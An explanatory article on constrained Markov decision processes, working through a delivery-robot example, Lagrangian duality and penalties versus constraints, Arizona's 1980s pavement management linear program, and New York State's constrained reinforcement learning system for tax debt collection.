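# Constrained Markov Decision Processes: How Constraints over Long Horizons Are Specified and Enforced

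## Background: rewards, costs and budgets in step-by-step decisions

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step and tries to earn as much reward as it can while keeping one or more costs, counted separately from the reward, within set limits. The agent might be a highway department deciding which roads to repave this year, or a robot learning to cross a room without hitting anything. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes CMDPs as the usual way to write safety requirements into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error.

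It builds on the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state. The word "Markov" refers to a restriction on that rule: the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probabilities of its actions if the agent randomizes. The expected return of a policy is the total reward it earns, averaged over all the ways a run might go:

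$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies rewards once for each step of delay. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 100. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest $J$.

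A CMDP adds cost functions $c_1,\dots,c_m$. Each attaches a number to every state and action and counts whatever a constraint restricts, such as collisions or fuel. Each cost has an expected discounted total of its own, $J_{c_i}(\pi)$, and a budget $d_i$. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,m.$$

A policy that meets all $m$ limits is feasible. Reward plays no part in that test, so a policy that overspends a budget by a hair is out no matter how much it earns. (Discounted budgets take some getting used to. With $\gamma=0.99$, a budget of 10 permits a steady rate of one unit of cost every ten steps, since a rate of 0.1 per step adds up to 10.)

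The standard treatment is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation*, updated in March 2026, still refer readers to it for details. Altman had queues and networks in mind, and the publisher, Routledge, describes the book's subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, lists additional constraints among the main elements of Derman's 1970 book on Markovian decision processes, so Kushwaha and colleagues give Altman slightly too much credit when they say he introduced the framework.

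### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot must choose between two routes. The fast route runs through a corridor where people walk, and has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1. The slow route avoids the corridor, and has a reward of 4 and a cost of 0. The budget is 0.25. The robot makes only one choice for the whole trip, so discounting has no effect.

Always taking the fast route costs four times the budget. Always taking the slow route is feasible and earns a reward of 4, but it uses none of the budget. A robot that takes the fast route with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $p$ and an expected reward of $10p+4(1-p)=4+6p$. Reward increases with $p$, so the best feasible policy uses the largest $p$ that the budget allows, which is 0.25. This policy chooses a route at random before each trip and has an expected reward of 5.5.

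An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state, and the same policy is optimal wherever the run begins. A CMDP can lose both properties. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows this with an example that has two states, left and right, and in which only the first step counts. From the left state the agent can stay, which yields nothing, or move right, which yields +1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward that must average at least 0. In the right state the only action yields +1 on both. If every run starts on the left, the agent has to stay. If a quarter of the runs start on the right, their surplus on the second reward offsets some moves in the other runs, and the best policy moves from the left state a third of the time. The best behavior in one state therefore depends on how often runs start in the other.

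Under the standard constraint, a policy does not need memory. For any policy that uses the whole history of a run, there is a policy with the same expected reward and costs that depends only on the current state, though it may randomize. When the model is small and fully known, a linear program can find the best such policy. The program optimizes over occupancy measures, which give the discounted share of time a policy spends on each state-action pair.

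Randomized policies are still hard to accept in some applications. If a website chooses at random what each customer sees, someone will eventually ask who is accountable for the result, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* raises the same worry about autonomous driving. But ruling out randomization makes the problem much harder. Even deciding whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly on all large problems. The proof uses a map of $N$ towns joined by one-way roads, where a traveler earns a reward of 1 for each departure from the home town. A deterministic policy earns exactly $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ only if its route visits every town once before returning home. Two constraints, an upper and a lower bound, force the return to equal that number, so finding a feasible policy means solving the Hamiltonian cycle problem,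 which is known to be hard.

### Forms of constraint

The robot's budget of 0.25 is a limit on the average cost per trip, and each trip has a cost of either 0 or 1. Whether a limit on the average is acceptable depends on what the cost represents. Researchers have defined several other kinds of limit, and the same number has quite different effects under them.

| Form | What must stay within the limit | The robot, with a limit of 0.25 |
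|---|---|---|
| Expected total | The summed cost of a run, averaged over all runs | Fast route with probability 0.25; earns 5.5 |
| Long-run average | The cost per step (here, per trip) as trips go on without end | Fast route on one trip in four, by die or by fixed rota; earns 5.5 per trip |
| Probability of violation | The chance that a run ever enters an unsafe state | If the corridor counts as unsafe, fast route with probability 0.25; earns 5.5 |
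| Total in every run | The summed cost of each single run | Slow route only; earns 4 |
| Every step | The cost of each single step | Slow route only; earns 4 |

The standard CMDP constraint limits the expected total cost. Limits on the total in every run and on every step are hard constraints, meaning they must hold in each run and not just on average. Here they reduce the robot's expected reward by 1.5. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) write more generally, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that requirements that must hold with certainty usually increase safety but reduce reward.

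Some differences between these forms appear only over several steps. If a robot stays in the corridor for three steps, the count of unsafe steps rises by 3, but the run still counts as only one violation. The probability of ever being unsafe therefore cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Because that probability is hard to limit directly, designers often limit the undiscounted expected count instead and accept some excess caution, a substitution that Wachi and colleagues justify with this bound. Limits on each step also differ from limits on the total. Ten doses of a drug can each respect the maximum dose and still add up to more than a patient should have.

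State augmentation means adding a record of the past to the state, so that a rule about history can be applied using only the current state. If the state includes the remaining budget, a limit on the total cost of a run becomes a rule that no action may cost more than what is left. With discounting, the remaining budget also grows by a factor of $1/\gamma$ per step, because later costs count for less. *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* shows that a limit on total discounted cost that must hold with certainty can be built into an ordinary MDP this way and solved with standard methods.

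### The price of a cost

Another way to get back to an ordinary MDP is to have the agent maximize a single score, the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. The weight $\lambda$ is called the Lagrange multiplier and is never negative.

With a penalty of $\lambda$, the fast route scores $10-\lambda$ and the slow route scores 4. If $\lambda$ is below 6, the robot takes the fast route on every trip and uses four times its budget. If $\lambda$ is above 6, it always takes the slow route and uses none of its budget. At exactly 6, both routes score 4, and so does every mixture of them. No fixed penalty therefore singles out the right mixture, which takes the fast route on one trip in four.

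The price does pin down the value of the problem, though. Add the budget back at the same price, so that the robot pays only for what it spends beyond 0.25 and earns credit for what it saves:

$$L(p,\lambda)=4+6p+\lambda\,(0.25-p)$$

For a feasible policy the last term is zero or more, so $L$ is at least as large as the reward. The highest $L$ at a given multiplier $\lambda$, $g(\lambda)=\max(10-\lambda,\,4)+0.25\lambda$, is therefore an upper bound on the reward of any feasible policy. This bound is 10 at $\lambda=0$, 7 at $\lambda=4$, 5.5 at $\lambda=6$ and 6 at $\lambda=8$. The lowest bound, 5.5, is called the dual value, and it equals the reward of the best mixture. This equality, known as strong duality, holds for finite CMDPs under mild conditions, a result for which Kushwaha and colleagues cite Altman. The minimizing $\lambda$ of 6 also means that, near this budget, each extra 0.01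 of permitted cost raises the best achievable reward by 0.06.

### Why a penalty is not the same as a constraint

Instead of setting a budget, many engineers choose a penalty by hand, subtract it from the reward and train on the result. This often works reasonably well. But a penalty only sets how much reward a unit of cost cancels, so the amount of cost can change when the rewards do, whereas a constraint limits that amount directly. Suppose the designer sets the penalty at 6.5. The fast route, with a reward of 10, then scores 3.5 against 4 for the slow route, so the robot keeps to the slow route. If deliveries become slightly more valuable and the fast route's reward rises to 11, it scores 4.5, and the robot goes through the corridor on every trip. With a budget of 0.25, it would have used the corridor on one trip in four both before and after the change.

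With the right multiplier, a penalty gives the same optimal value as the constraint (5.5), and the best constrained policy is among those that maximize the penalized score. But someone has to find that multiplier, and 6 was easy to find only because the example supplies every reward and cost in advance. Someone also has to choose the right policy from those that tie for the highest score. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy breaks even, but only an even mix is safe once the opponent can respond. The robot's multiplier responds too. If the robot always takes the fast route, it goes over budget and the multiplier should rise; if it always takes the slow route, it stays under budget and the multiplier should fall. The multiplier stays at 6 only if the robot takes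 the fast route on one trip in four. Algorithms that adjust the multiplier during training rely on this feedback.

The post uses the same point to argue against a narrow reading of Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that maximizing the expected sum of a single number captures everything people mean by goals. If a single reward made the one-in-four mixture of the robot's two routes optimal, it would also make each route optimal on its own. This objection applies only while the states and actions stay the same, so it no longer applies once state augmentation changes the states.

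Outside CMDPs, there may be no penalty coefficient for which the correct answer even ties for best. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, grant that the right coefficient works in convex problems, where the trade-off curve between objective and constraint has no dents. Their nonconvex example is to choose $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ to minimize $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is $x=\pi/6$, where the cosine is about 0.87. The penalty version has no limit and minimizes $\cos x+c\sin x$ instead. For every $c$ below 1 the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where the sine is twice the limit, and for every $c$ above 1 it is at 0, where the sine is 0. At $c=1$ the two ends tie with a score of 1, as in the robot's dilemma, but here the correct answer scores 1.37, so no tie-breaking rule can recover it.

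A CMDP avoids this problem through randomization. A coin flip between the two ends would give an average sine and an average cosine of 0.5 each, which is better than the best single point. But training usually produces one network with one set of weights, and Ramirez and colleagues argue that deep learning problems rarely have the convexity that would make a fixed coefficient safe.

Their evidence on tuning is more modest. In one experiment, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70 percent. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest produced averages of 54 percent or less, and the six largest produced averages of 75 percent or more. A method that adjusted the multiplier during training hit the target for 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid, with 84 percent accuracy compared with 74 percent for the penalty that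 came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might well find a coefficient that works, so the experiment shows only that the search can take many attempts. Each attempt is a full training run, and few are practical with a large model.

Ramirez and colleagues also make an argument that may matter more for safety requirements than the mathematics. An outsider can check a stated limit, and anyone who loosens it visibly changes the requirement. Lowering a penalty coefficient also loosens the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. They still recommend penalties for preferences with no natural threshold, where a hard limit would be more precise than the problem warrants. They also accept that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a limit met on the training data may be exceeded on new data, a weakness that penalties share.

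## Arizona's highways: long-run road standards solved as a linear program

In fiscal year 1980–81 the Arizona Department of Transportation began planning its road repairs by looking for the cheapest plan that would keep at least a certain share of roads in good condition and at most a certain share in bad condition. Golabi, Kulkarni and Way (1982) describe the system, which covered all 7,400 miles of the state's highway network, in *A Statewide Pavement Management System*. Medury and Madanat (2013), in *Incorporating Network Considerations into Pavement Management Systems*, count it among the first uses of MDPs in managing infrastructure.

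Arizona sought to spend as little as possible while keeping its roads up to a set standard. This problem has the same form as the delivery robot's, which was to earn as much reward as possible within a limit on risk. If each dollar spent counts as a negative reward and each mile in bad condition has a cost of 1, the road standard becomes a limit on bad miles. The main difference is that Arizona's standards apply to long-run averages, so a bad road in twenty years counts as much as a bad road now.

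### Condition states and treatments

A road's state is its condition, sorted into a fixed number of classes. The actions are treatments, such as a thin seal, a new layer of asphalt, or routine upkeep alone. For each state and treatment, the model gives the probability that the road will be in each possible state a year later. Wang and Zaniewski (1996), in *20/30 Hindsight*, explain that these probabilities cover both the wear from traffic and weather and the improvement that different levels of funding can buy.

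A mountain road full of trucks wears out faster than a quiet desert road, so one set of probabilities can't describe every road in the state. Li, Xie and Haas report in *Reliability-Based Processing of Markov Chains for Modeling Pavement Network Deterioration* that a revised version of the Arizona model had 45 condition states and 15 categories of highway, based on traffic volume, region and the road's function in the network.

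Those numbers are small, but a model that lists the condition of every road in a network quickly becomes too large to solve, because each added road multiplies the number of states. Medury and Madanat show that with 8 possible conditions, 5 roads have 32,768 combinations and 10 roads have more than a billion. Arizona's method avoids this by tracking the share of the network in each condition, and the share of those roads that gets each treatment, instead of individual roads. The number of shares is the same whether the network has 74 miles of road or 7,400.

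### The linear program

These shares are the occupancy measure from the background section, without the discounting. Write $x(s,a)$ for the long-run share of the network that is in state $s$ and receives treatment $a$. For a single road, $x(s,a)$ is also the share of years that it spends in that state getting that treatment. The department wants to choose the shares so as to minimize the average yearly cost per mile,

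$$\min_x\;\sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a),$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the price of the treatment. It cannot choose any shares it likes, because roads wear out at their own pace. The shares must satisfy

$$\sum_a x(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for every state } s,$$

$$\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)=1,\qquad x(s,a)\ge 0.$$

The first line is the flow balance. Its left side is the share of the network in state $s$ this year, and its right side is the share that arrives there from last year's states and treatments, including roads that stayed put. In the long run the two have to match, or the shares would still be changing. The second line only says that the shares are not negative and add up to the whole network. The standards come last:

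$$\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{good}}\sum_a x(s,a)\ge g,\qquad \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{bad}}\sum_a x(s,a)\le b.$$

Arizona needed both, since with many condition states a road can be neither good nor bad.

The objective and constraints use only sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers, so the problem is a linear program. Computers could already solve linear programs of this size in 1980. Dividing each share by the total for its state turns the solution into a policy, where $\pi(a\mid s)=x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$ is the fraction of roads in state $s$ that should get treatment $a$.

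### A network with two conditions

Suppose roads are either good or bad. A good road turns bad within a year with probability 0.2. Repairing a bad road costs 10 and always makes it good the next year, while a bad road left alone stays bad. The department requires 75 percent of its roads to be good.

The unknowns are the shares of good roads ($x_G$), bad roads under repair ($x_R$) and bad roads left alone ($x_N$). Repairs have to keep up with wear, so flow balance for the good roads gives $x_G=0.8x_G+x_R$, or $x_R=0.2x_G$. The yearly cost per road is $10x_R=2x_G$, which rises with the share of good roads, so the cheapest plan keeps exactly 75 percent of roads good. That gives $x_G=0.75$, $x_R=0.15$ and $x_N=0.10$. The department repairs 0.15 out of 0.25, or 60 percent, of its bad roads each year and pays 1.5 per road in the network.

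On a network of Arizona's size, 5,550 miles would be good and 1,850 bad. Each year 1,110 good miles would turn bad, and crews would repair 1,110 of the bad ones and leave the other 740.

In terms of $x$, the share of good roads and the cost are simple sums. If the unknown were instead $f$, the fraction of bad roads to repair, the share of good roads would be $f/(0.2+f)$ and the cost would be $2f/(0.2+f)$, neither of which is linear. Such formulas are a mild nuisance with two states but become unmanageable with 45.

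The solution also shows how much a stricter standard would cost. Since the cost is $2x_G$, each additional percentage point of good road costs 0.02 per road per year. This is again the Lagrange multiplier, which needs no separate search here because solving a linear program produces the multipliers along with the shares. The figure applies only up to a standard of 83.3 percent, because five roads in six are good at any time even if crews repair every bad road every year. No amount of spending on these treatments can meet a standard of 90 percent.

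This calculation assumes that the wear rate is known to be 0.2. If good roads turn bad with probability 0.25 and the department still repairs 60 percent of the bad ones, the share of good roads settles at 70.6 percent and the network misses its standard. To meet it, the department would have to repair 75 percent of the bad roads at a cost of 1.875, a quarter more than planned. Agencies often have little evidence for such numbers. Li and colleagues describe another pavement model, with 18 classes of road, whose builders derived the probabilities partly from questionnaires filled in by engineers.

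### Splitting the bad roads

Without the 75 percent standard, the cheapest plan in this example would repair nothing. The cheapest plan that meets the standard repairs some bad roads and leaves others. A policy that picks one action per state can't do this, because it must repair either all the bad roads, which costs 1.67, or none, which fails the standard.

The number of standards limits how many states a plan needs to split between treatments. A linear program that has a solution also has one at a corner of the region its constraints allow, where the number of nonzero shares is at most the number of independent equations and limits. The flow balance and the total together supply one independent equation per state, so with $m$ standards, a corner has at most $m$ more nonzero shares than there are states. If every state occurs, each has at least one nonzero share, which leaves at most $m$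 for additional treatments. For one category of road with 45 states and two standards, the department would need to split at most two states between treatments. In each of the other states, every road would get the same treatment.

Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, prove a related result for much larger state spaces, where the limits apply to total costs up to a final state. With $J$ constraints, an optimal policy can be a mixture of at most $J+1$ policies that never randomize. The two-condition network has one constraint, so two such policies should be enough. One mixture that works assigns 90 percent of the miles to "always repair" and 10 percent to "never repair". Of all miles, the first group contributes $0.9\times 5/6=0.75$ in good condition and $0.9\times 1/6=0.15$ under repair, and the second contributes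 0.10 that stay bad. These shares and their cost are the same as in the earlier plan.

For people who use the roads, the two plans are very different. In one, the department picks a new 60 percent of the bad roads at random each year to repair, so a road that has just turned bad has about a 1 percent chance ($0.4^5$) of going five years without repair. In the other, the department never repairs 740 miles of bad road. The linear program cannot distinguish the plans because its objective and standards depend only on the shares, which are identical. A department that objects to the second plan has to add a rule against it. One way is state augmentation, which replaces "bad" with "bad for one year", "bad for two years" and so on, so that the department can require repair in, say, the third year, though each added year of memory increases the number of states.

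Randomization is much easier to accept here than it was for the website or the autonomous car, because nobody has to make decisions at random. Treating bad roads with probability 0.6 means treating 60 percent of the bad miles, and engineers can choose which ones. The network is also large enough to keep the share of good roads close to its average. If each mile wore out independently and crews picked roads at random, the number of good miles in a given year would have a standard deviation of about 37, or half a percentage point of the network. About half of all years would still fall slightly short of a standard set at the exact average. The actual variation is likely to be larger, because a harsh winter damages many roads at once.

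Medury and Madanat point out that agencies still need engineering judgment or extra software to turn the shares into a list of projects. They also describe a constraint that the shares cannot express, a limit on how much road capacity repairs may take away. The capacity lost depends on which stretches crews close, and the shares do not contain that information. If four stretches of road form a single route, closing any one of them interrupts the traffic, but if they run side by side, drivers can switch to another.

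In earlier work, the same two researchers dealt with part of the problem by giving each road its own yes-or-no variable for each treatment in the current year and keeping the shares for later years. The agency solves the model again every year. The plan is still optimal when the only task is to divide up a budget. With limits on particular roads, the plan is feasible but may not be optimal, because those limits apply only to the first year.

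### Getting from present roads to the standard

The long-run program describes a network whose mix of road conditions no longer changes from year to year. It doesn't consider the current condition of the roads, so Arizona paired it with a short-run model to plan the years before the network reached that steady state. The short-run model starts from the network's current condition and has separate shares for each year, which must follow from the previous year's shares according to the same probabilities.

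Suppose only 60 percent of the roads in the two-condition network are good today. Without repairs, 48 percent of the network will be good next year, so reaching 75 percent by then requires repairing 27 percent of the network, at an average cost of 2.7 per road across the whole network. If the department can spend at most 2.0 per road each year, it can reach 75 percent in three years by spending 2.0, 2.0 and about 1.55.

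If the short-run program's only standard is 75 percent good roads after three years, the cheapest plan makes no repairs for the first two. Early repairs partly wear off before the deadline, so relying on them to meet it costs more. The share of good roads drops to 38 percent, and then crews repair 44 percent of the network in the final year. The total cost is about 4.4 per road, compared with about 5.5 for the steadier plan. The optimization correctly solves the problem it is given, so to prevent this decline the department has to set standards for the intermediate years too.

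### Savings and replacement

Golabi and colleagues report that the system saved 14 million dollars in its first year, almost a third of Arizona's budget for preserving roads. They forecast savings of 101 million over the next four years, or about 25 million a year, well above the first year's result. These savings are estimates, because they depend on what the department would have spent without the system. The estimates also came from people with a stake in the system. Kulkarni worked for Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a firm that helped develop it, and Way worked for the department. The department and the firm shared a 1982 management science award for the work, but the award does not independently confirm the savings.

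Sebaaly and four coauthors were less enthusiastic in *Development of Pavement Network Optimization System* (2001), a report for Nevada's transportation department that reviewed the methods Woodward-Clyde had helped develop for Alaska, Arizona and Kansas. They doubted that many people in the field could thoroughly understand the methods, which would leave agencies dependent on consultants for every update, and they thought it would be very hard to explain them to legislators. They also suspected that the methods used probabilities to make up for a lack of confidence in the underlying predictions. Their detailed example is Alaska, where the model of maintenance costs explained only 20 percent of the variation in the data, but this is little evidence about Arizona's numbers. The complaint about complexity applies more to Arizona, though it concerns the method more than the standards. A legislator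 can easily understand a requirement that 75 percent of roads be good, but has a harder time seeing why it leads to work on one road and not another.

The system was still in operation across the whole network in 1996, according to Wang and Zaniewski, but new software replaced it a decade later. Zaghloul, Helali and Bekheet (2006), in *Development and Implementation of Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) Pavement Management System*, write that the probabilistic approach had been adequate for the department's original requirements. The department now wanted the same tools to support maintenance and repair projects on particular stretches of road. It chose a product from Stantec, which also wrote the report, so the favorable account of the new software calls for some caution.

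The replacement divides the highways into sections and uses decision trees to match treatments to them, but it still addresses a version of the 1980 question. Users can fix the funding and look for the most effective work program, or fix the required performance and look for the cheapest one. Zaghloul and colleagues tested the software on the years 2000 to 2003 and tracked measures including the percentage of interstate sections with a serviceability rating below 3.5. Arizona's original limit on bad roads applied to the same sort of quantity. A later report for the Arizona Department of Transportation describes the current system as a commercial web application that meets federal reporting requirements.

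### Long-run averages without a linear program

The linear program works because every set of shares that satisfies the flow balance results from some policy. This is true of the two-condition network, but not of every CMDP with long-run averages. In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) credit Altman with the result for unichain models, in which any fixed policy eventually settles into a single group of recurring states. They then study weakly communicating models, which meet a weaker condition: some policy can keep moving among all the states that matter, but other policies may get stuck in one part of the model.

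Suppose a repair crew works in one of two districts and each month either stays or moves to the other. The department wants the crew to spend half its time staying in each district and none of it moving. These shares, 0.5 for staying in each district and 0 for each move, satisfy the flow balance because moves into and out of each district are both zero. But no policy based only on the crew's current district produces them. A crew that never moves spends all its time where it started, and a crew that leaves the first district but never the second ends up in the second and stays there. If the crew moves with a probability of 1 percent each month, the shares are 0.495 for staying in each district and 0.005 for each move. Smaller positive probabilities bring the shares arbitrarily close to the target but never reach it.

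The set of achievable shares is thus a triangle missing one edge, except for that edge's two corners. It is no longer convex, because the midpoint between those corners is not achievable, so it cannot be the feasible set of a linear program. Yu and colleagues prove that in weakly communicating models with finitely many states and actions, every corner and every interior point of the region that the flow balance allows is achievable, so only parts of the boundary can be missing.

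That is enough for strong duality to hold, as it did in the robot example. Interior points come arbitrarily close to any missing optimum, so the best value is the same as if the boundary were complete. For any fixed multiplier, the combined score has a maximum at a corner, and no corners are missing. The proof requires only that some policy meets the constraints. Methods that apply a multiplier to violations therefore have a sound basis in these models, and Yu and colleagues use this result to analyze an algorithm that learns when the probabilities are unknown.

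Their argument does not extend to multichain models, where there may be no policy that connects the different parts. A model would be multichain, for example, if a department could rebuild a road in either concrete or gravel but could never change the material afterwards. In such models, corners and interior points may also be missing, and Yu and colleagues consider it unclear whether strong duality still holds for policies that depend only on the current state.

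## New York's tax collection: legal rules, required order and staff limits

The New York State Department of Taxation and Finance could not list every condition a debtor might be in, the way Arizona's engineers could for a road. It described each debtor by about 200 features, and even if every feature were a yes or no, there would be about $10^{60}$ combinations. The department also had to follow the law on how a state may collect debts, and its staff had limited time. In December 2009 it began using a system, built with IBM, that recommends the next step in each case. Abe, Melville and colleagues (2010) describe the system in *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

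Before that, every case in the department's call center followed the same path, as Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues (2012) explain in *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State*. Staff phoned the debtor, issued a warrant if the debt remained unpaid, and then took money from any bank account or wages they could find. A chronic delinquent got the same first phone call as someone who had paid on time for years.

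The new system chooses among 11 actions, including doing nothing. A letter or a warrant takes 0.01 hours of staff time, seizing money from a bank account takes 0.09, a phone call 0.14 and an in-person visit 0.625. Four other actions move the case to another office, which takes no time in itself but creates work for that office later. The call center has 225 staff hours a day, enough for about 1,600 phone calls if it does nothing else. The features describing each taxpayer include the total debt, the tax paid last year and the number of bankruptcy filings.

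### Permitted actions

Department staff wrote a catalog of about 300 legal and business rules. One rule forbids sending a letter to an address known to be invalid, and another forbids writing to a taxpayer who has an active promise to pay within 30 days. A rules engine, software that applies written rules to data, checks each case against the catalog and marks each action as permitted or forbidden. The optimizer can choose only permitted actions.

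This is a hard constraint, so the policy cannot choose a forbidden action, however much revenue it is expected to raise. A designer could get the same result by giving each forbidden action a cost of 1 and setting the budget to 0, but removing the action from the list is simpler and needs no budget or multiplier.

The lists work only for rules about one case at one time. For example, the department may not want to send related taxpayers to different offices, but the lists cannot express this rule because whether one assignment is acceptable depends on the other. A separate module deals with such conflicts after the optimizer has finished.

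### A warrant before a levy

A levy is a legal seizure in which a bank or another third party must hand over a debtor's money. The New York State Department of Taxation and Finance must file a tax warrant before it can levy, according to its page *Levies*. A warrant has the force of a civil judgment and gives the state a claim on the debtor's property, according to its page *Tax warrants*. Before filing a warrant, the department must demand payment and then wait 21 days, or ten business days for debts of $100,000 or more, under section 692 of the tax law, *Collection, levy and liens*. It can skip the wait if delay would put the money at risk.

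The rule "no levy without a warrant" depends on past events, so the system handles it by state augmentation. One of its features is the number of warrants in force against the taxpayer, and Rule 2601 in the catalog permits a levy only if that number is at least one. The system also sorts call center cases into "warranted" and "unwarranted" before making any finer distinctions.

The rule prevents unlawful levies, but it does not make warrants worth issuing. Their value comes from the two kinds of state. Suppose a phone call brings in $100 on average, a warrant $20, and a levy on a warranted case $500. A call brings in more than a warrant immediately, but over two periods with a discount factor of 0.9, two calls are worth $100+0.9\times100=190$ dollars, while a warrant followed by a levy is worth $20+0.9\times500=470$ dollars.

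Staff limits can reverse this ranking. If the office has time to levy on only one warranted case in ten and phones the rest, the second period is worth an average of $140, and the warrant is worth $20+0.9\times140=146$ dollars, so two calls are better. In this example, a warrant is the better first step only if more than about 22 percent of warranted cases go on to a levy. The optimizer therefore has to include staff limits when it estimates what each action is worth, not only when it assigns work.

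Abe and colleagues see signs of this foresight in what the system learned. In one group of cases without a warrant, it recommended warrants for 97 percent. The group was defined partly by having at least one source of money that a levy could reach. The result fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it, because people with such a source may also be more likely to pay once they receive a warrant.

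### A limit for each day

Abe and colleagues replaced the standard limit on total cost with a limit on each period:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,c_i(s,a)\Big]\le b_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the mix of cases across the population, $c_i(s,a)$ is the time an action takes in office $i$, and $b_i$ is the office's hours for the period divided by the number of cases.

This describes staff hours better. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, 225 hours a day gives a discounted total of 22,500. But a limit of 22,500 on the total would also allow 2,250 hours a day for ten days followed by almost no work, and a call center can't use next month's staff hours now.

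The new limit also made learning much easier. Checking a policy against a cumulative limit requires predicting its costs far into the future, while checking it against the per-period limit requires only the present mix of cases, which the researchers could estimate from past records. They therefore knew before each round of learning which policies were allowed, and could adapt an ordinary learning algorithm with one main change, which was to pick the best allocation for all the cases together instead of the best action for each case separately.

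In exchange, they had to assume that the mix of cases stays about the same whatever the department does, arguing that today's collection actions will not change the population of taxpayers much. That is plausible for debts and incomes but less so for warrants, since each new warrant adds to the number of cases that have one. If a policy doubled that number, the same staff could levy on only half as large a share of those cases, but the learner would still calculate the value of a warrant from the old share. The error was probably small in practice, since the number of warrants fell by 9 percent in the first year, according to Miller and colleagues.

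The change also excluded limits that accumulate over time, such as an overtime budget that managers could save for a busy month or a limit of three enforcement actions against one taxpayer in two years. The department could still write the enforcement limit as a rule if a feature counted the actions.

### Learning from past cases

The training data came from a few hundred thousand taxpayers and had about a million records, each with the state of a case, the action taken and the payments that followed. The time between actions varied, so the researchers used a method that measures value per unit of time. The advantage of action $a$ in state $s$ is

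$$A(s,a)=\frac{Q(s,a)-\max_{a'}Q(s,a')}{\Delta t},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted revenue from taking $a$ now and acting well afterwards, and $\Delta t$ is the time until the next state. In an unconstrained problem the best action has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one. The constrained version replaces the maximum with the value of whatever action the allocation assigns. An action can then have a positive advantage, which means that it would bring in more than the assigned action but the department lacks the staff or permission for it.

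Each round of learning begins with a regression that divides the cases into segments and estimates the benefit $R(x,a)$ of each action $a$ in each segment $x$. A linear program then chooses $M(x,a)$, the number of cases in segment $x$ that get action $a$:

$$\max_M \sum_{x,a} R(x,a)\,M(x,a)$$

The chosen actions must stay within each office's limit on hours, and every case must get exactly one action, which may be "no action". To apply the rules, the program splits the segments further until all the cases in a segment belong to the same office and have the same permitted actions. Finally, the learner updates its estimates by adding the value of the next state under the new allocation to the payment that followed each past action. The next round begins with a new regression on the results.

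Arizona's linear program accounted for future periods through its flow balance equations. New York's covers a single period and accounts for the future only through the estimates $R(x,a)$. The first round of estimates counts only immediate payments, so the estimated value of a warrant is low. Later rounds also include the value of the levies that the warrant permits.

As in Arizona, the solution can assign different actions to similar cases. In one segment of 1,625 apparently collectible debts, the program sent 201 to a district office and recommended no action for the rest. Nothing in the model distinguished the 201 from the others.

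### Testing the policy on old data

The researchers wanted to know how much the new policy would have collected before they used it, but they had data only on what staff did under the old one. To correct for this, they weighted each case by the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's. If staff had levied in 20 percent of a group of cases and the new policy would levy in 60 percent, each levied case counts three times. Abe and colleagues report a significant advantage for the new policy that grew steadily over six rounds of learning.

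Reweighting can give wrong estimates when staff acted on information missing from the data. If an agent chose to levy because a debtor had mentioned a large deposit on the phone, the method overestimates what a levy would collect in other cases. The researchers also had to estimate the old policy's probabilities, because nobody had recorded them. The payments in the data also depend on what staff did later in each case, so the calculation estimates the result of following the new policy for one action and the old policy after that.

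The researchers had better evidence that including the limits in the learning itself helps. On two other data sets, one of charity mailings and one of marketing by the department store Saks Fifth Avenue, they compared their method with one that ignored the limits during learning and applied them only when allocating actions. Their method did better in the later rounds on both. On the charity data, the final gap was about 4 percent of what the original mailings had earned. However, the researchers had to invent the limits for these tests, and the calculation again relied on reweighting.

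### The revenue claim

Collections of overdue taxes rose by $83 million, or 8.2 percent, from 2009 to 2010. Miller and colleagues estimate that collections usually grow 2 to 4 percent a year, and they attribute $40 million to $50 million of the increase to the system. They expected it to add $120 million to $150 million over three years. The state had spent about $4 million on the project, and IBM had spent about $5 million on research.

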